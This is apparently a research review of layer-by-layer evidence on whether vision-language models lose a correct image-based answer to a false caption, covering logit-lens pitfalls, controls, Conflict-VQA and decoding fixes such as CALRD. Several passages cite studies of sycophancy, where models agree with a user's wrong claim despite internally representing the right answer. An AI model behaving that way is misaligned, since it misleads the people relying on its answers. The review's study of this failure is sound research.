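The share of failures that shift towards the claim is high in every row, including the rows where the claimed answer led from the start. The share with a positive early log-ratio is more informative because it ranges from 2% to 98%. Li and colleagues report that 85% of failures shifted towards the text, while 89% of the correct answers given under a false caption shifted towards the image. This contrast is partly a result of the grouping, since correct answers have to end with a positive log-ratio. Their finding that the log-ratio of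 failures was positive in the middle layers is much stronger evidence of an override.

Noisy early readings are a realistic assumption. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a study of reliability in vision-language models, found that in some model families the correct token's margin stayed near zero for many layers before rising sharply in the late layers.

This problem is well known in other fields. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, gives the example of neurons whose average firing rate does not respond to a manipulation. If researchers split the neurons by their baseline activity, the low ones seem to rise and the high ones seem to fall. The split itself produces these opposite trends, because a neuron that was low by chance tends to be higher at the next measurement. Splitting answers into failures and successes has a similar effect,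 except that the split is based on the end of the sequence instead of the start.

Lining up curves by an event before averaging them can also create a false trend. *Tamping Ramping* simulated 1,000 trials of a decision in which the dopamine level fluctuated only by noise. When the trials were lined up at the moment of decision and averaged, the level appeared to climb steadily beforehand, partly because decisions were more likely when the level was high. Lining up readings by the transition layer can mislead in the same way, because that layer is defined as the place where a question's readings change most. The averages will therefore show a sharper break than averages at a fixed layer.

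One remedy is to repeat the layer readings on the same questions without the misleading text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) did this with text-only models told not to use a certain word. It split the prompts into failures, where the model used the word anyway, and successes. Without the instruction, the word's probability rose almost identically in both groups, to 0.94 for failures and 0.93 for successes among the prompts that most strongly invited it. With the instruction, it ended at 0.86 for failures and 0.22 for successes. The groups differed only with the instruction present, so the split had not just separated two kinds of prompt. Another remedy is to average over every question asked with a false claim, whatever the model answered. This avoids selection but mixes overridden answers with answers that survived.

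### What a late override has to show

Given the selection problem, a result can be called a late override when it meets four conditions. The image-consistent answer's lead in the middle layers must be larger than noise, and it must depend on the image. The model must lose that lead when the false claim is present and keep it otherwise. The pattern must also appear in individual questions as well as in the average.

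Telling a real lead from noise requires a baseline. In their text-only study of sycophancy, Chen and colleagues plotted the probabilities of the correct option and the user's wrong option alongside the mean probability of the remaining two, which had no support from either side. For the banana, the log-ratio of two colours that appear in neither the picture nor the caption, such as red and green, would provide a similar baseline. Its spread across questions at each layer shows how large a lead can arise by chance.

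Researchers also require a lead to last. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who studied pictures that conflict with learned expectations, counted a crossover only if the lead persisted at the next layer. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, which studied text-only models, used a stricter rule: the hinted answer had to exceed the correct one by at least 0.05 in probability at every layer from the crossover onwards. A fixed margin suits multiple-choice letters, which tend to take up most of the probability. In the middle layers of a vision-language model, both colours might have probabilities well under 0.05, so neither could lead by that much.

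Checking many layers raises the risk of mistaking noise for a reading that favours the image. If ten middle layers each gave independent noise around zero, the chance that at least one of them favoured the image would be 1 − (½)¹⁰, over 99.9%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but a researcher who looks for the best layer will still usually find one that favours the image by chance. *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, a paper on brain imaging, describes the same error of choosing interesting brain regions and testing them on the same data. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half avoids this.

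The remaining requirements call for controls, in which researchers change one part of the input or the analysis and read the layers again.

| Control | What changes | What a real override should show |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | The prompt has no caption | The image-consistent answer keeps its lead to the output |
| True claim | An accurate statement replaces the false one | The lead also lasts to the output |
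| Swapped image | The text stays, and the picture shows another colour | The middle-layer lead moves to the new colour |
| Blank image | The text stays, and the picture shows nothing | No middle-layer lead |
| Exchanged answers | The picture and the caption trade colours | The lead follows the picture, whichever word it favours |
| Shuffled labels | Chance decides which questions count as failures | The gap between failures and successes disappears |
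| Answerable questions only | The analysis drops questions the model gets wrong from the image | The middle-layer lead remains |

### Does the lead come from the image?

The banana is a poor example in one respect, because bananas are usually yellow and even a model that ignored the picture would favour "yellow". In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models scored 100% when they identified and counted features of well-known subjects in unmodified images, but struggled when the researchers altered the images. Their correct answers on the originals could have come largely from memory. Similarly, a middle-layer lead for "yellow" might come mostly from a learned expectation, rather than from the image, before the caption outweighs it.

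Swapping the image tests whether the image-consistent answer's lead comes from the picture. If LLaVA-1.6 receives a picture of a green banana with the same "brown" caption, "green" should now take that lead. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues built their study on such pairs, with a standard and an altered picture of each object, and could measure how far the picture alone moved the hidden states. Their prompts contained no false captions, but the method would transfer easily. A blank image is simpler to produce, but it is a less ordinary input than a swapped image. The model has probably seen few blank images in training and may respond oddly to one.

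Swapping which answer the image supports and which the caption claims tests for bias in the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that both lenses are biased in early layers, with rare tokens dominating the logit lens's top predictions and common tokens dominating the tuned lens's. If a lens overrates "yellow", the bias raises the log-ratio when "yellow" is the image-consistent answer and lowers it when "yellow" is the claimed answer. Suppose a yellow car with a "brown" caption gives a middle-layer log-ratio of +1.0, and a brown car with a "yellow" caption gives −0.4. The average, +0.3, is the true lead of the image-consistent answer, and half the difference, 0.7, is the bias. A car works better than a banana because it has no expected colour, and an expected colour would be counted as bias.

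Multiple-choice questions need the same care with letters and positions. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) used 100 questions about depth in images, with correct answers balanced between "a" and "b" and between the left and right sides of the picture. Without such balance, a model that tends to answer "a" whatever the image shows can appear to be using the image.

### Does the claim cause the loss?

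A late fall in the log-ratio is not enough to show an override, because it can also happen without any false claim. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) is a good example of a matched comparison. It gave a small text-only Llama model worked examples with misleading labels, or a control version, and read both runs with the same lens and the same target token. Both runs reached about 100% accuracy at layers 9 to 11 of 16. By layer 14, the misled run had fallen to 0%, while the control was still at 49%.

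Roughly half of the fall also happened in the control, and the labels account for the other 49 points. Reporting only the misled run would have doubled the apparent size of the effect. The paper argues that the comparison cancels any bias in the lens, since both runs use the same lens. That holds for the difference between the runs, but it is weaker support for the claim that the model had computed the correct answer by layer 9, because a lens biased toward the target token would also give near-perfect scores in both runs. The paper bases its causal conclusion on activation patching, which does not depend on a lens.

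Testing each condition separately is also a common mistake. According to *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, a significant effect in one group and none in another does not show that the groups differ, so researchers need to compare the two directly. For an override, that means subtracting the shift without the false claim from the shift with it for each question, at the same layers in both runs.

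The right comparison run depends on what researchers want to exclude. Removing the caption leaves the image as the only source, but it also shortens the prompt and changes its layout. Li and colleagues kept the layout and replaced a single statement, so their two runs match closely. But their accurate caption states the answer, so a positive log-ratio in that run does not show what the image contributes. A caption of the same length that does not mention the banana's colour would separate the image's contribution from the caption's.

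Filtering out questions that the model cannot answer has its own drawbacks. Li and colleagues kept 5,252 of their 5,969 questions for Qwen3-VL but only 1,212 for LLaVA-1.5, so the two models' layer curves describe largely different sets of questions. Even a filter that uses the image alone keeps questions about familiar objects that the model answers from memory, so such a filter works best with colours that the model would not guess.

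Shuffling the labels tests only whether a gap between groups could be due to chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) shuffled them 1,000 times with text-only models and compared the real gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers at each layer with the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps. A gap above that threshold is unlikely to be chance. But shuffling does not remove the selection problem, since failures and successes really do differ near the output. To address that problem, it would be more useful to shuffle which of the two answers counts as image-consistent and test whether the middle-layer lead remains.

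### Averages and single questions

Most studies plot the average log-ratio at each layer, which can show a gradual decline that occurs in none of the individual questions. If ten failures each flip abruptly from +1 to −2, one at each layer from 16 to 25, the average falls by 0.3 per layer and turns negative at layer 19. The transition layer also varies in real models. Li and colleagues report substantial variation between questions, with a median at 75% of the model's depth.

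Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether a smooth ramp in averaged recordings reflects a ramp in each trial. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* notes that the ramp can also come from trials that each contain a single step at a different time. The study fitted both patterns to individual trials, and about half looked more like a ramp and half more like a step. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* adds that averaging suppresses whatever varies independently from trial to trial, which is often the interesting part of a difficult decision.

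Averaging over failures can completely hide overrides. If half of the failures go from +1 to −2 and the other half from −1 to −2, the early average is zero. The model then appears to favour neither answer early on, although half of the failures are overrides.

Averaging across failures can make an override seem typical when it happened in only one case. Suppose nine failures have a middle-layer log-ratio of −0.2 and the tenth has +5. The average is +0.32, and since all ten end on the claimed answer, the average curve turns from positive to negative. But in nine of the ten cases, the claimed answer was already ahead in the middle layers. Extreme values like +5 are more likely when a lens skips the final normalisation, as the formula in Li and colleagues' paper does.

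A paper could settle most of these doubts by reporting the share of failures in which the image-consistent answer led by more than the noise margin for several layers and then lost. Plotting individual questions also helps. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues draw traces for individual questions behind their averages and show the distribution of crossover layers. The crossovers clustered near the output in Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 and were more spread out in DeepSeek-Janus.

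An individual trace is still noisy evidence, so the case for an override has to come from many questions. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, the correct token's margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA-1.5, 0.70 in PaliGemma and 0.63 in Qwen2-VL, where 0.5 is chance. The paper calls this strongly predictive, which seems generous for the lowest figure.

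### Why yes/no questions are risky

Some models' bias towards "yes" can look exactly like an override. *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL tended to answer "yes" even when the correct answer was "no". According to *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), the bias appears in many kinds of binary tasks.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains why the yes-no format is hard to interpret. A single token reflects the model's verdict, its bias toward the word "yes" or "no", and its bias toward whichever option the prompt lists first. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, using moral dilemmas without images. These biases were widespread and differed from model to model, and the largest were almost entirely about the form of the answer.

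The main danger in interpreting layer readings is a bias toward "yes" that grows with depth, as it did in the Jacobian-lens experiment on LLaVA-1.5. If the claimed answer is always "yes", this growing bias will lower the log-ratio whether or not there is a false claim.

Li and colleagues' data may have this problem. They describe their dataset as requiring open-ended answers, but one of its six question types asks whether an object is present. For that type, they instruct GPT-4o to write a false caption that describes the absent object as present when the correct answer is "no". When the correct answer is "yes", GPT-4o has to choose an absent object and rewrite the question about it. Either way, the claimed answer becomes "yes". The instructions also turn questions about positions and activities into yes/no questions. Separate curves for colours and counts would show how much of the average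 reversal depends on the word "yes".

Reversing the question is an easy test. If there is no lamp, "yes" is the image-consistent answer to "Is the lamp missing?" Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that rewording a question about colour left the same answer ahead in 93.9% of cases on average. For questions about size, changing "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" cut the agreement to 48–54%, close to chance. They suspect that the models were partly matching keywords instead of comparing the objects.

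## What the layers show when a caption contradicts the image

Most of the direct evidence for late override under false captions comes from Li and colleagues' paper. All of its published layer curves come from one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. Other groups have examined the layers of similar models under related conflicts, and their results only partly agree with the paper's.

### Building Conflict-VQA

To compute a log-ratio at every layer, researchers need to know which word the image supports and which the caption supports. Existing collections of image–text conflicts lacked one or both of these labels, so Li and colleagues built their own, Conflict-VQA. They took images from VrR-VG, a dataset that lists the objects in each picture and the relations between them, and matched them with questions from TDIUC, an older question-answering dataset. The six types of question cover object presence, colour,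 other attributes, counts, positions and activities.

The researchers used the answer recorded in TDIUC as the image-consistent answer, then altered it with a rule for each question type to produce the claimed answer. Counts changed by one or two, "left" became "right", a colour became another plausible colour, and "running" became "walking". They discarded questions where the wrong answer was implausible in the scene.

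GPT-4o then wrote an accurate caption and a false one for each question, each three to five sentences long. For a picture of a man in a kitchen, the captions differ only in his hair color, which is gray in the accurate one and blonde in the false one. Two researchers checked every pair against its image and dropped about 8% of the candidates, leaving 5,969 questions.

Some pairs are less clear-cut than the kitchen example. The banana caption makes its false claim over two sentences, first saying the banana "appears brown" and then comparing its colour to the darker tones of the donuts. It also correctly mentions "brown donuts", so a model that mixed up the two objects would give the same wrong answer as one that followed the false claim.

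### Which questions the layer analysis used

The layer analysis covers only each model's "competent subset", the questions that passed the five-trial filter with the accurate caption. The table shows each model's accuracy on the full dataset and the size of its subset.

| Model | Accurate caption | False caption | Drop in points | Competent subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7% | 39.6% | 11.1 | 2,017 (34%) |
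| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7% | 36.2% | 2.5 | 1,212 (20%) |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9% | 42.4% | 12.5 | 2,506 (42%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2% | 65.6% | 15.6 | 3,940 (66%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3% | 75.6% | 15.7 | 5,252 (88%) |

Requiring five correct answers removes most lucky guesses, since a model that picked "yes" or "no" at random would pass on only one question in 32. It also removes many unreliable answers. A model that gets a colour right 80% of the time would pass on only about a third of such questions.

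Passing the filter does not show that the model can read the answer from the image, because the accurate caption states that answer. The filter may even favour questions on which the model copies the caption, since copying is an easy way to give the same correct answer five times.

LLaVA-1.5's results are the hardest to interpret. It answered only 38.7% of questions correctly when the caption contained the answer, and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the caption was false, a net loss of about 150 correct answers out of 5,969. More answers could have changed, because some may have gone from wrong to right. The small drop seems to suggest that LLaVA-1.5 mostly ignored the captions, but it followed the image only 13.4% of the time in the experiment by Zhang, Ma and colleagues.

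LLaVA-1.5 may have failed many questions for reasons unrelated to the conflict, such as difficulty picking one detail out of a paragraph. Its correct answers were also unstable. The number of questions that passed all five trials was only about half of what its overall accuracy would suggest, compared with 96% for Qwen3-VL. The 1,212 questions that remain are probably an unusual sample, and too few answers changed under the false captions for LLaVA-1.5 to be a good model for studying overrides.

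### The curves for LLaVA-1.6

Li and colleagues divided the LLaVA-1.6-7B answers into three groups: correct answers under the accurate caption, correct answers under the false caption, and failures, in which the model followed the false caption. They plotted each group's average log-ratio at every layer.

In both groups of correct answers, the log-ratio stayed positive from the first layers to the last. In the failures, it was positive in the early and middle layers and turned negative in the late ones. This reversal is the main finding. The shift towards the claimed answer in 85% of failures is weaker evidence because of the selection problem. Among correct answers, 91% shifted towards the image-consistent answer under the accurate caption, and about the same share did under the false caption.

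In the other 15% of failures, the log-ratio did not fall after the transition, but the model still gave the claimed answer. So in most of these cases, the claimed answer was at least as far ahead before the transition as after it. These failures look more like early redirection than late override.

The positive log-ratio in the early layers favors the image-consistent answer, but this early lead is unlikely to come from the image. In the experiments that blocked attention between groups of tokens, image information reached the answer position only in the middle layers.

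The raised log-ratio in the middle layers might come from how the answers were chosen. The image-consistent answers describe real scenes, so they tend to be typical, while the answers claimed in the captions deliberately contradict those scenes. In one published example, the picture shows a round plate and the false caption describes a square one. A model that had seen only the question would probably favour "round", just as it would favour "yellow" for a banana. This preference could raise the log-ratio at every layer, including the middle ones.

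Li and colleagues also ran a second analysis that doesn't compare two chosen words. They took the most likely token in the whole vocabulary at the transition layer and measured how much of its probability remained at the output. In the failures, this token tended to have a high probability at the transition layer and lose most of it by the output, whereas in correct answers it mostly kept its probability.

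That is good evidence that something changes late in the failures, but it does not identify what was lost, because the measure uses whichever token ranks highest. That token could be "yellow" or an ordinary opening word such as "The". It would be easy to report how often the top token at the transition layer was the image-consistent answer.

### The banana, layer by layer

Li and colleagues trace only one individual question in detail, the one about the banana, again in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The transition layer for this question was layer 21 of 32.

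| Layers | Log-ratio of "yellow" to "brown" | Rank in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Positive | "yellow" above "brown" |
| Around 15 | Positive, at its peak | "yellow" above "brown" |
| 19 to 21 | Positive, below its peak | "yellow" reaches first place |
| After 21 | Negative | "brown" first, "yellow" around tenth |

Here the image-consistent answer, "yellow", was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary for a few layers, not just more likely than the claimed answer. The model would have said "yellow" if it had stopped at one of those layers. This is the clearest single example of a late override under a false caption.

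The change looks less sudden than the word "override" suggests. The log-ratio peaked at layer 15, several layers before "yellow" ranked first. Between layers 15 and 21, "yellow" rose in the vocabulary ranking, but its lead over "brown" shrank because the probability of "brown" was growing faster. The caption was therefore probably affecting the model before the transition layer, while the correct answer was still becoming readable.

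As in the averages, the picture may not explain all of the early lead. "Yellow" outranked "brown" in the shallow layers, probably too early for the picture to be the cause, so part of the lead may come from the model's expectation that bananas are yellow.

### How far the evidence reaches

When Li and colleagues ran the true-claim control, the image-consistent answer kept its lead through to the output, as expected. They did not report runs without a caption, with a swapped or blank image, or with the roles of the two answers exchanged. They also did not report how many individual failures had a clear lead for the image-consistent answer.

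The evidence for models other than LLaVA-1.6 is indirect. The entropy analysis covers all five models, but the log-ratio curves and shift percentages cover only LLaVA-1.6, and the project page adds none for the other four.

The claim that override occurs across architectures therefore rests on results from Li and colleagues' decoding method, which mixes the transition layer's prediction back into the output. The method raised accuracy under false captions in all five models, as expected if they all overrode correct answers. It also improved results on a benchmark without false claims, so some of the gain may come from correcting other kinds of error.

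There appears to be no independent replication on Conflict-VQA yet, but the paper dates only from June 2026. Plotting the same curves for Qwen3-VL would be especially useful because its competent subset is more than twice the size of LLaVA-1.6's and its accuracy is much higher.

### Why the late layers might favour the caption

Li and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. The language model inside a vision-language model was trained on far more text than image–text pairs. Developers typically add vision later, freezing the image encoder and updating only the connecting layer and the language model. On this account, the deeper layers retain patterns from text-only training and favour answers that the text supports.

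Li and colleagues present text-heavy training as a hypothesised cause and cite two studies in support. One found that models recognise objects in earlier layers and that language priors then suppress the recognition. The other found that image and text information combine mostly in the middle layers, after which processing becomes more linguistic. Neither result shows that text-heavy training is the cause. To test that, researchers would need to vary the training data, which they note requires access to the training corpora.

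The explanation also has a gap. Text-only training would teach a model that bananas are yellow, so in the banana case the learned expectation supports the correct answer. To say "brown", the model needs a tendency to take its answer from the surrounding text, even when the text is unusual. Language models plausibly learn that tendency too, but it differs from a strong prior about the world, and an experiment on one would not necessarily provide much evidence about the other.

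Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) offer another explanation in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, arguing that models often follow the text because it provides stronger evidence. They gave four small models 2,765 questions with an image and a passage that supported different answers. They blurred the images and replaced random words in the passages, using 36 combinations of the two. The models' preferences moved gradually towards whichever source remained more reliable.

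They then tried to predict each preference from simpler measurements. For every question, they recorded the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer in three conditions: with the question alone, with the passage added, and with the image added. The question alone gives the prior, π. Subtracting π from the other two gives the evidence from the text, e(T), and from the image, e(V). Their model of the joint preference is a weighted sum:

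s = β(T) · e(T) + β(V) · e(V) + π

The two weights β are the same for every question, and a positive s means that the model prefers the text's answer.

An invented example shows how a model can follow the text while giving the image more weight. Suppose the log-odds of "brown" over "yellow" are −2 with only the question, +6 with the question and caption, and −5 with the question and picture. The caption therefore contributes 8 and the picture −3. With weights of 0.8 for text and 1.2 for the image, the sum is 6.4 − 3.6 − 2 = 0.8, and the model answers "brown". The model gives each unit of image evidence 1.5 times the weight of text evidence, but the caption supplies much more evidence than the picture.

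Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on questions where at most one source was degraded, then tested them on new questions where both were. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variance in the preferences, compared with 45% to 61% for a rule that follows the more confident source. This supports the view that models blend the two sources instead of choosing one.

The captions in Conflict-VQA state the wrong answer directly and confidently, so they probably supply very strong evidence for it. If so, a model could follow them without any special bias in its late layers. Barua and colleagues measured only outputs, so their study does not show when the image and the caption each affect the answer. If the image's contribution reached the answer position a few layers before the caption's, the decoded answer would change from "yellow" to "brown" even in a model that only added up evidence.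 That model would show a late override without suppressing the correct answer.

### Layer readings of other false text

The closest lens study, from another group, is *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families simple images, such as a red square on a white background, with a text that gave the shape another colour. They made images harder to read with extra shapes and partial occlusion, and made texts harder by giving the colour indirectly. An easy text states that the square is blue, and a hard one says that it has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

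They counted a case as a conflict only if the model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. This guarantees that the model can produce an answer from the picture, which the competent subsets of Li and colleagues do not. They also measured the entropy H of each of these single-source answers, and from them the relative uncertainty:

ΔH = 2 · (H(text) − H(image)) / (H(text) + H(image))

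A negative ΔH means that the model is more certain about the text than about the image. As ΔH rose, all six models followed the text less often. Each model had its own balance point, the ΔH at which it followed the text and the image equally often. The Qwen models followed the image even when the text was somewhat easier, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

Zhang and colleagues then used a logit lens to find the top prediction at each layer, and counted how often it switched between the image's answer and the text's. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched an average of 1.43 times per question when ΔH was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier. In a control, the text gave a colour for a different shape, so it didn't contradict the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B switched only 0.35 times on these prompts, so most of the switching depended on the conflict.

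These counts fit poorly with late override as the usual explanation. An average of 0.71 switches means that at least 29% of the clear cases had none. The count also includes switches in either direction, so some of the other cases may have switched from the text's answer to the image's. When the text was much easier than the image, the text's answer tended to take a solid lead in the early to middle layers and keep it. A plain false caption seems likely to be much easier than the image, and in one worked example, the easiest text produced this pattern.

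Li and colleagues also used LLaVA-1.6-7B for their curves, so the two studies differ on what should be similar cases. One possible reason is that the Conflict-VQA captions run to several sentences about a real scene, while the coloured-shape descriptions average about 23 words. The model may need more layers to find the relevant claim in the longer text. The selection of failures and the typical-answer problem could also have raised the early part of the Conflict-VQA curves. Running both sets of questions through the same lens, with the same rule for counting a lead, would show how much of the difference remains.

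### Captions that distract without contradicting

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, also found little sign of an early lead for the image-consistent answer, though their captions were irrelevant rather than false. In one item, the question asks for the colour of a flag in a painting, and the caption discusses scenes from Greek mythology. The researchers had an AI system answer each question from the image alone, the text alone, and both, and kept an image question only if the text alone was not enough. For each of seven models, they studied the questions that the model answered correctly from the image but got wrong once the caption was present. These were 3.4% to 13.6% of the questions that the model could answer from the image.

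The questions were multiple choice, and the researchers decoded the probabilities of the four option letters at every layer. Each letter stayed near chance (25%) until a layer between 45% and 89% of the way through, depending on the model, when probability shifted abruptly to one option. When a model answered incorrectly, probability shifted to the wrong option, and the correct letter fell below chance without having had a clear lead on average.

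This is closer to early redirection than to late override. In most models in the study, the margin between the correct option and the best wrong one already varied across questions before the caption was added. This image-only margin predicted which answers the caption would flip with an AUROC of 0.87, and the caption mostly changed answers with small margins.

Decoding answer letters limits what these readings can show. To answer with a letter, a model has to work out the colour and then find which option contains it, so "pink" could be the leading answer in the middle layers while the letter B still has no advantage. Decoding the colour words at the same layers would test this. Averages over many questions might also hide a minority of real overrides.

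### Where the false text enters

Methods other than the lens show that the text already affects early layers. Hua and colleagues paired images with captions that named the wrong object, such as a dog captioned as a cat. Using one of their datasets, they trained linear probes on four models to recover the object in the image and the object named in the caption. After the early layers, the probes recovered both with high accuracy, whether the question asked about the image or the caption.

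They also clustered the hidden states and checked whether the clusters matched the images or the captions. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny, low-resolution photographs, the clusters in Qwen2.5-VL consistently matched the captions, even when the question was about the image, and the model answered these questions poorly. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, the clusters matched whichever source the question asked about, and the model answered well. This evidence is only suggestive, because clusters describe the whole hidden state and not the model's next word. Still, the CIFAR-100 failures do not look like cases in which the model favored the image-correct answer in earlier layers and later overrode it.

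*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that lead models to follow false statements in the instruction itself. After checking that a model could count the objects in a picture, the researchers asked it to describe one to five more than there were, for example four waterlilies when there were three. The three models followed the false number in 43–64% of cases. Switching off three to ten attention heads per model cut this to 1–10% and raised the share of descriptions with the true number from 31–46% to 71–78%. Switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers made little difference.

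The most influential heads were mostly in early layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, seven of the top ten were in the first layer, and none of the most influential heads in any of the three models was later than layer 17. Late override is still possible, because an early head could copy the false number to a position where later layers read it, and the false number could then overtake the correct one in the late layers. In that case, switching off the early head would prevent the override without showing where it happens. A lens reading of the same prompts, with and without those heads, would show whether the correct number had ever ranked above the false one.

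*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counted individual cases where an image conflicts with learned expectations, using altered pictures of familiar things in which the number of parts differs from the usual one. Among the failures, a probe gave the true count more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 62.5% for one with 7 billion. The study included only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. Because it used trained probes rather than a lens, the results show that the true number was readable, but not that the model was about to say it. No one appears to have published a comparable count for false captions.

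## What restoring the intermediate answer recovers

If a model forms the image-consistent answer in its middle layers and loses it near the output, mixing scores decoded from a middle layer into the final scores should correct the error. Some decoding methods do this without retraining. They change only the final scores, whereas activation patching and steering alter hidden states. Accuracy gains from these methods are only rough evidence of late override, because accuracy can also rise for other reasons.

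### DeCo and invented objects

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Can See?*, studied models that mention objects missing from the picture, using prompts that contained no false claims. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and collected every object it invented. For each one, they gave the model its own text up to that word, such as "Additionally, there is a", and read the next-word probabilities at every layer.

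They kept the cases where the most likely output words, together covering 90% of the probability, included at least one object that was in the picture. In the layers before the output, a real object often led the invented one by a set margin, mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 32. When they removed the image, the invented object was still among the likely words in 91.05% of cases, which suggests that it came from the language model's prior.

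A lead for a real object over an invented one is weaker evidence than a lead for "yellow" over "brown". Many words can correctly follow "there is a", and any real object counted, so a lead was easier to find. The filter also removed cases where no real object was a likely word at the output, so the experiment does not show how common the pattern is among all invented objects.

Their correction method, DeCo, looks through layers 20 to 28 for the one that gives any of the likely words its highest probability. It adds that "anchor" layer's logits to the final ones:

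corrected logits = final logits + α · p · anchor logits

Here p is the highest probability at the anchor layer, and α is a strength that the user sets, between 0.1 and 0.6 in the experiments. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions containing an invented object fell from 45.0% to 37.8%. On another set of images, the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell slightly, from 48.9% to 47.5%.

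### How CALRD works

DeCo corrects every token, whereas Li and colleagues designed Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding (CALRD) to intervene mainly when the layer readings suggest an override. CALRD cannot use the log-ratio, because computing it requires knowing which answer the image supports.

CALRD first finds the transition layer and takes the most likely token there. That token's probability at the transition layer is the anchor confidence, D. Its retention, ρ, is the share of that probability left at the output, capped at 1:

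ρ = min(1, P(output) / D)

The strength of the correction is λ = D · (1 − ρ), and CALRD uses it to blend the two sets of logits:

blended logits = (1 − λ) · final logits + λ · transition-layer logits

When the token loses probability, D · (1 − ρ) simplifies to D − P(output), so λ is how much probability the transition layer's most likely token loses by the output. A token that falls from 70% to 10% gives a λ of 0.6, and one whose probability stays the same gives 0. The model repeats the procedure for every token it generates.

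The invented five-layer readings from earlier show what this does to the captioned banana:

| | yellow | brown | the | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition layer | 70% | 25% | 5% | +1.03 |
| Last layer | 10% | 85% | 5% | −2.14 |
| Blend with λ = 0.6 | 41% | 52% | 6% | −0.24 |

The blended log-ratio is 0.4 × (−2.14) + 0.6 × 1.03 = −0.24, so the answer is still "brown". CALRD detected the override and corrected for it, but the lead of "yellow" in the middle layer was too small to change the answer. If the transition layer had given 90% to "yellow" and 5% to "brown", λ would be 0.8, the blended log-ratio would be +1.88, and the answer would be "yellow" with 81% probability.

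This rule does not refer to the image, so if the middle layers favour the caption's answer and the late layers correct it, CALRD will work against the correction. It will also restore "The" if that is the top token at the transition layer.

The rule also depends on how the logits are normalised. Li and colleagues say that λ = 0 gives ordinary decoding, but this is true only if the last layer's logits include the final normalisation, which their formula omits. If their code normalises the last layer but not the transition layer, the two sets of logits are on different scales, and the transition layer may count for much more than expected from λ.

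### How many errors it repairs

Li and colleagues tested CALRD on two datasets that involve false text about an image, Conflict-VQA and PhD-icc. PhD-icc has 16,844 pairs of yes/no questions with incorrect context. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, before and after CALRD, and the net share of errors repaired, which is the accuracy gain divided by the original error rate.

| Model | Conflict-VQA | Errors repaired | PhD-icc | Errors repaired |
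|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 39.61% → 44.12% | 7.5% | 41.08% → 49.62% | 14.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.20% → 41.90% | 8.9% | 27.72% → 36.35% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.35% → 49.51% | 12.4% | 28.23% → 36.52% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.61% → 70.15% | 13.2% | 51.30% → 56.20% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.58% → 77.42% | 7.5% | 60.32% → 63.68% | 8.5% |

LLaVA-1.6, for example, got 57.65% of the Conflict-VQA questions wrong. CALRD raised its accuracy by 7.16 points, which cut its errors by a net 12.4%. CALRD may have repaired more errors while breaking some correct answers. The gains on Conflict-VQA were similar with other ways of choosing tokens, between 3.2 and 7.4 points.

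The PhD-icc gains are harder to interpret. Three of the models started well below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, and stayed below it with CALRD. Replacing some of their answers with random ones would also have raised their accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6 on Conflict-VQA with parts of CALRD removed or replaced. Accuracy fell from 49.5% to 47.3% without the confidence term and to 45.1% without retention. Using a fixed layer at 75% of the model's depth, the median depth of the transition layer, gave 45.9%, about half of the full gain. Choosing the layer for each question therefore accounts for about the other half.

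### Gains from methods with the opposite logic

If the override account is right, adding middle-layer readings should help and subtracting them should hurt. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which Li and colleagues used as a baseline, subtracts an earlier layer's reading from the final one. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), it does this because earlier layers tend to encode lower-level information such as parts of speech, while later layers encode more meaning.

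| Change in Conflict-VQA accuracy, in points | DoLa | DeCo | CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | −6.9 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | +3.9 | +1.8 | +5.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.6 | −1.8 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.5 | −0.3 | +1.8 |

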